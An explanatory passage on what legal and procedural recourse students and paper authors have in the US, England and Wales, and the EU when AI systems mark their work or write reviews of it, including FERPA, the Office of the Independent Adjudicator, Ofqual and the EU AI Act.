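In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets students or their parents inspect education records and ask schools to correct inaccurate ones. It does not let them contest whether a grade was deserved. A student could use it to fix a score that the school recorded incorrectly, but not one that a machine misjudged, as in Lowell, where an essay worth 6 received a 0. Massachusetts and Texas corrected such scores through their own checking procedures.

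The system is similar in England and Wales. Students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which can check whether the university followed its own procedures but can't overrule academic judgment, including the mark a piece of work deserves. The usual justification for this limit is that an expert has read the work and outsiders shouldn't second-guess the result. That justification fails if no academic has read it, so a student whose university let a model set the mark should have a good case that the complaint concerns procedure.

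Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, said in 2024 that exam boards using AI as the sole marker would not comply with its rules. A pupil who doubts a GCSE mark can still ask for a review through the school.

Researchers who submit papers for review have the least legal protection. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention peer review, and neither do the American hiring laws. An author in Europe might cite the Nowak case to argue that a review is personal data about the author, but many authors can already read their reviews, so this would gain them little. They usually lack a second opinion from someone who hasn't relied on a model.

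Each conference or journal sets its own rules on whether reviewers have to disclose AI use, whether authors can complain about a review and whether anyone will replace it. An author who receives 40 machine-written questions can withdraw the paper and submit it somewhere else, or write to the organisers, who may have only a few days to deal with thousands of papers.
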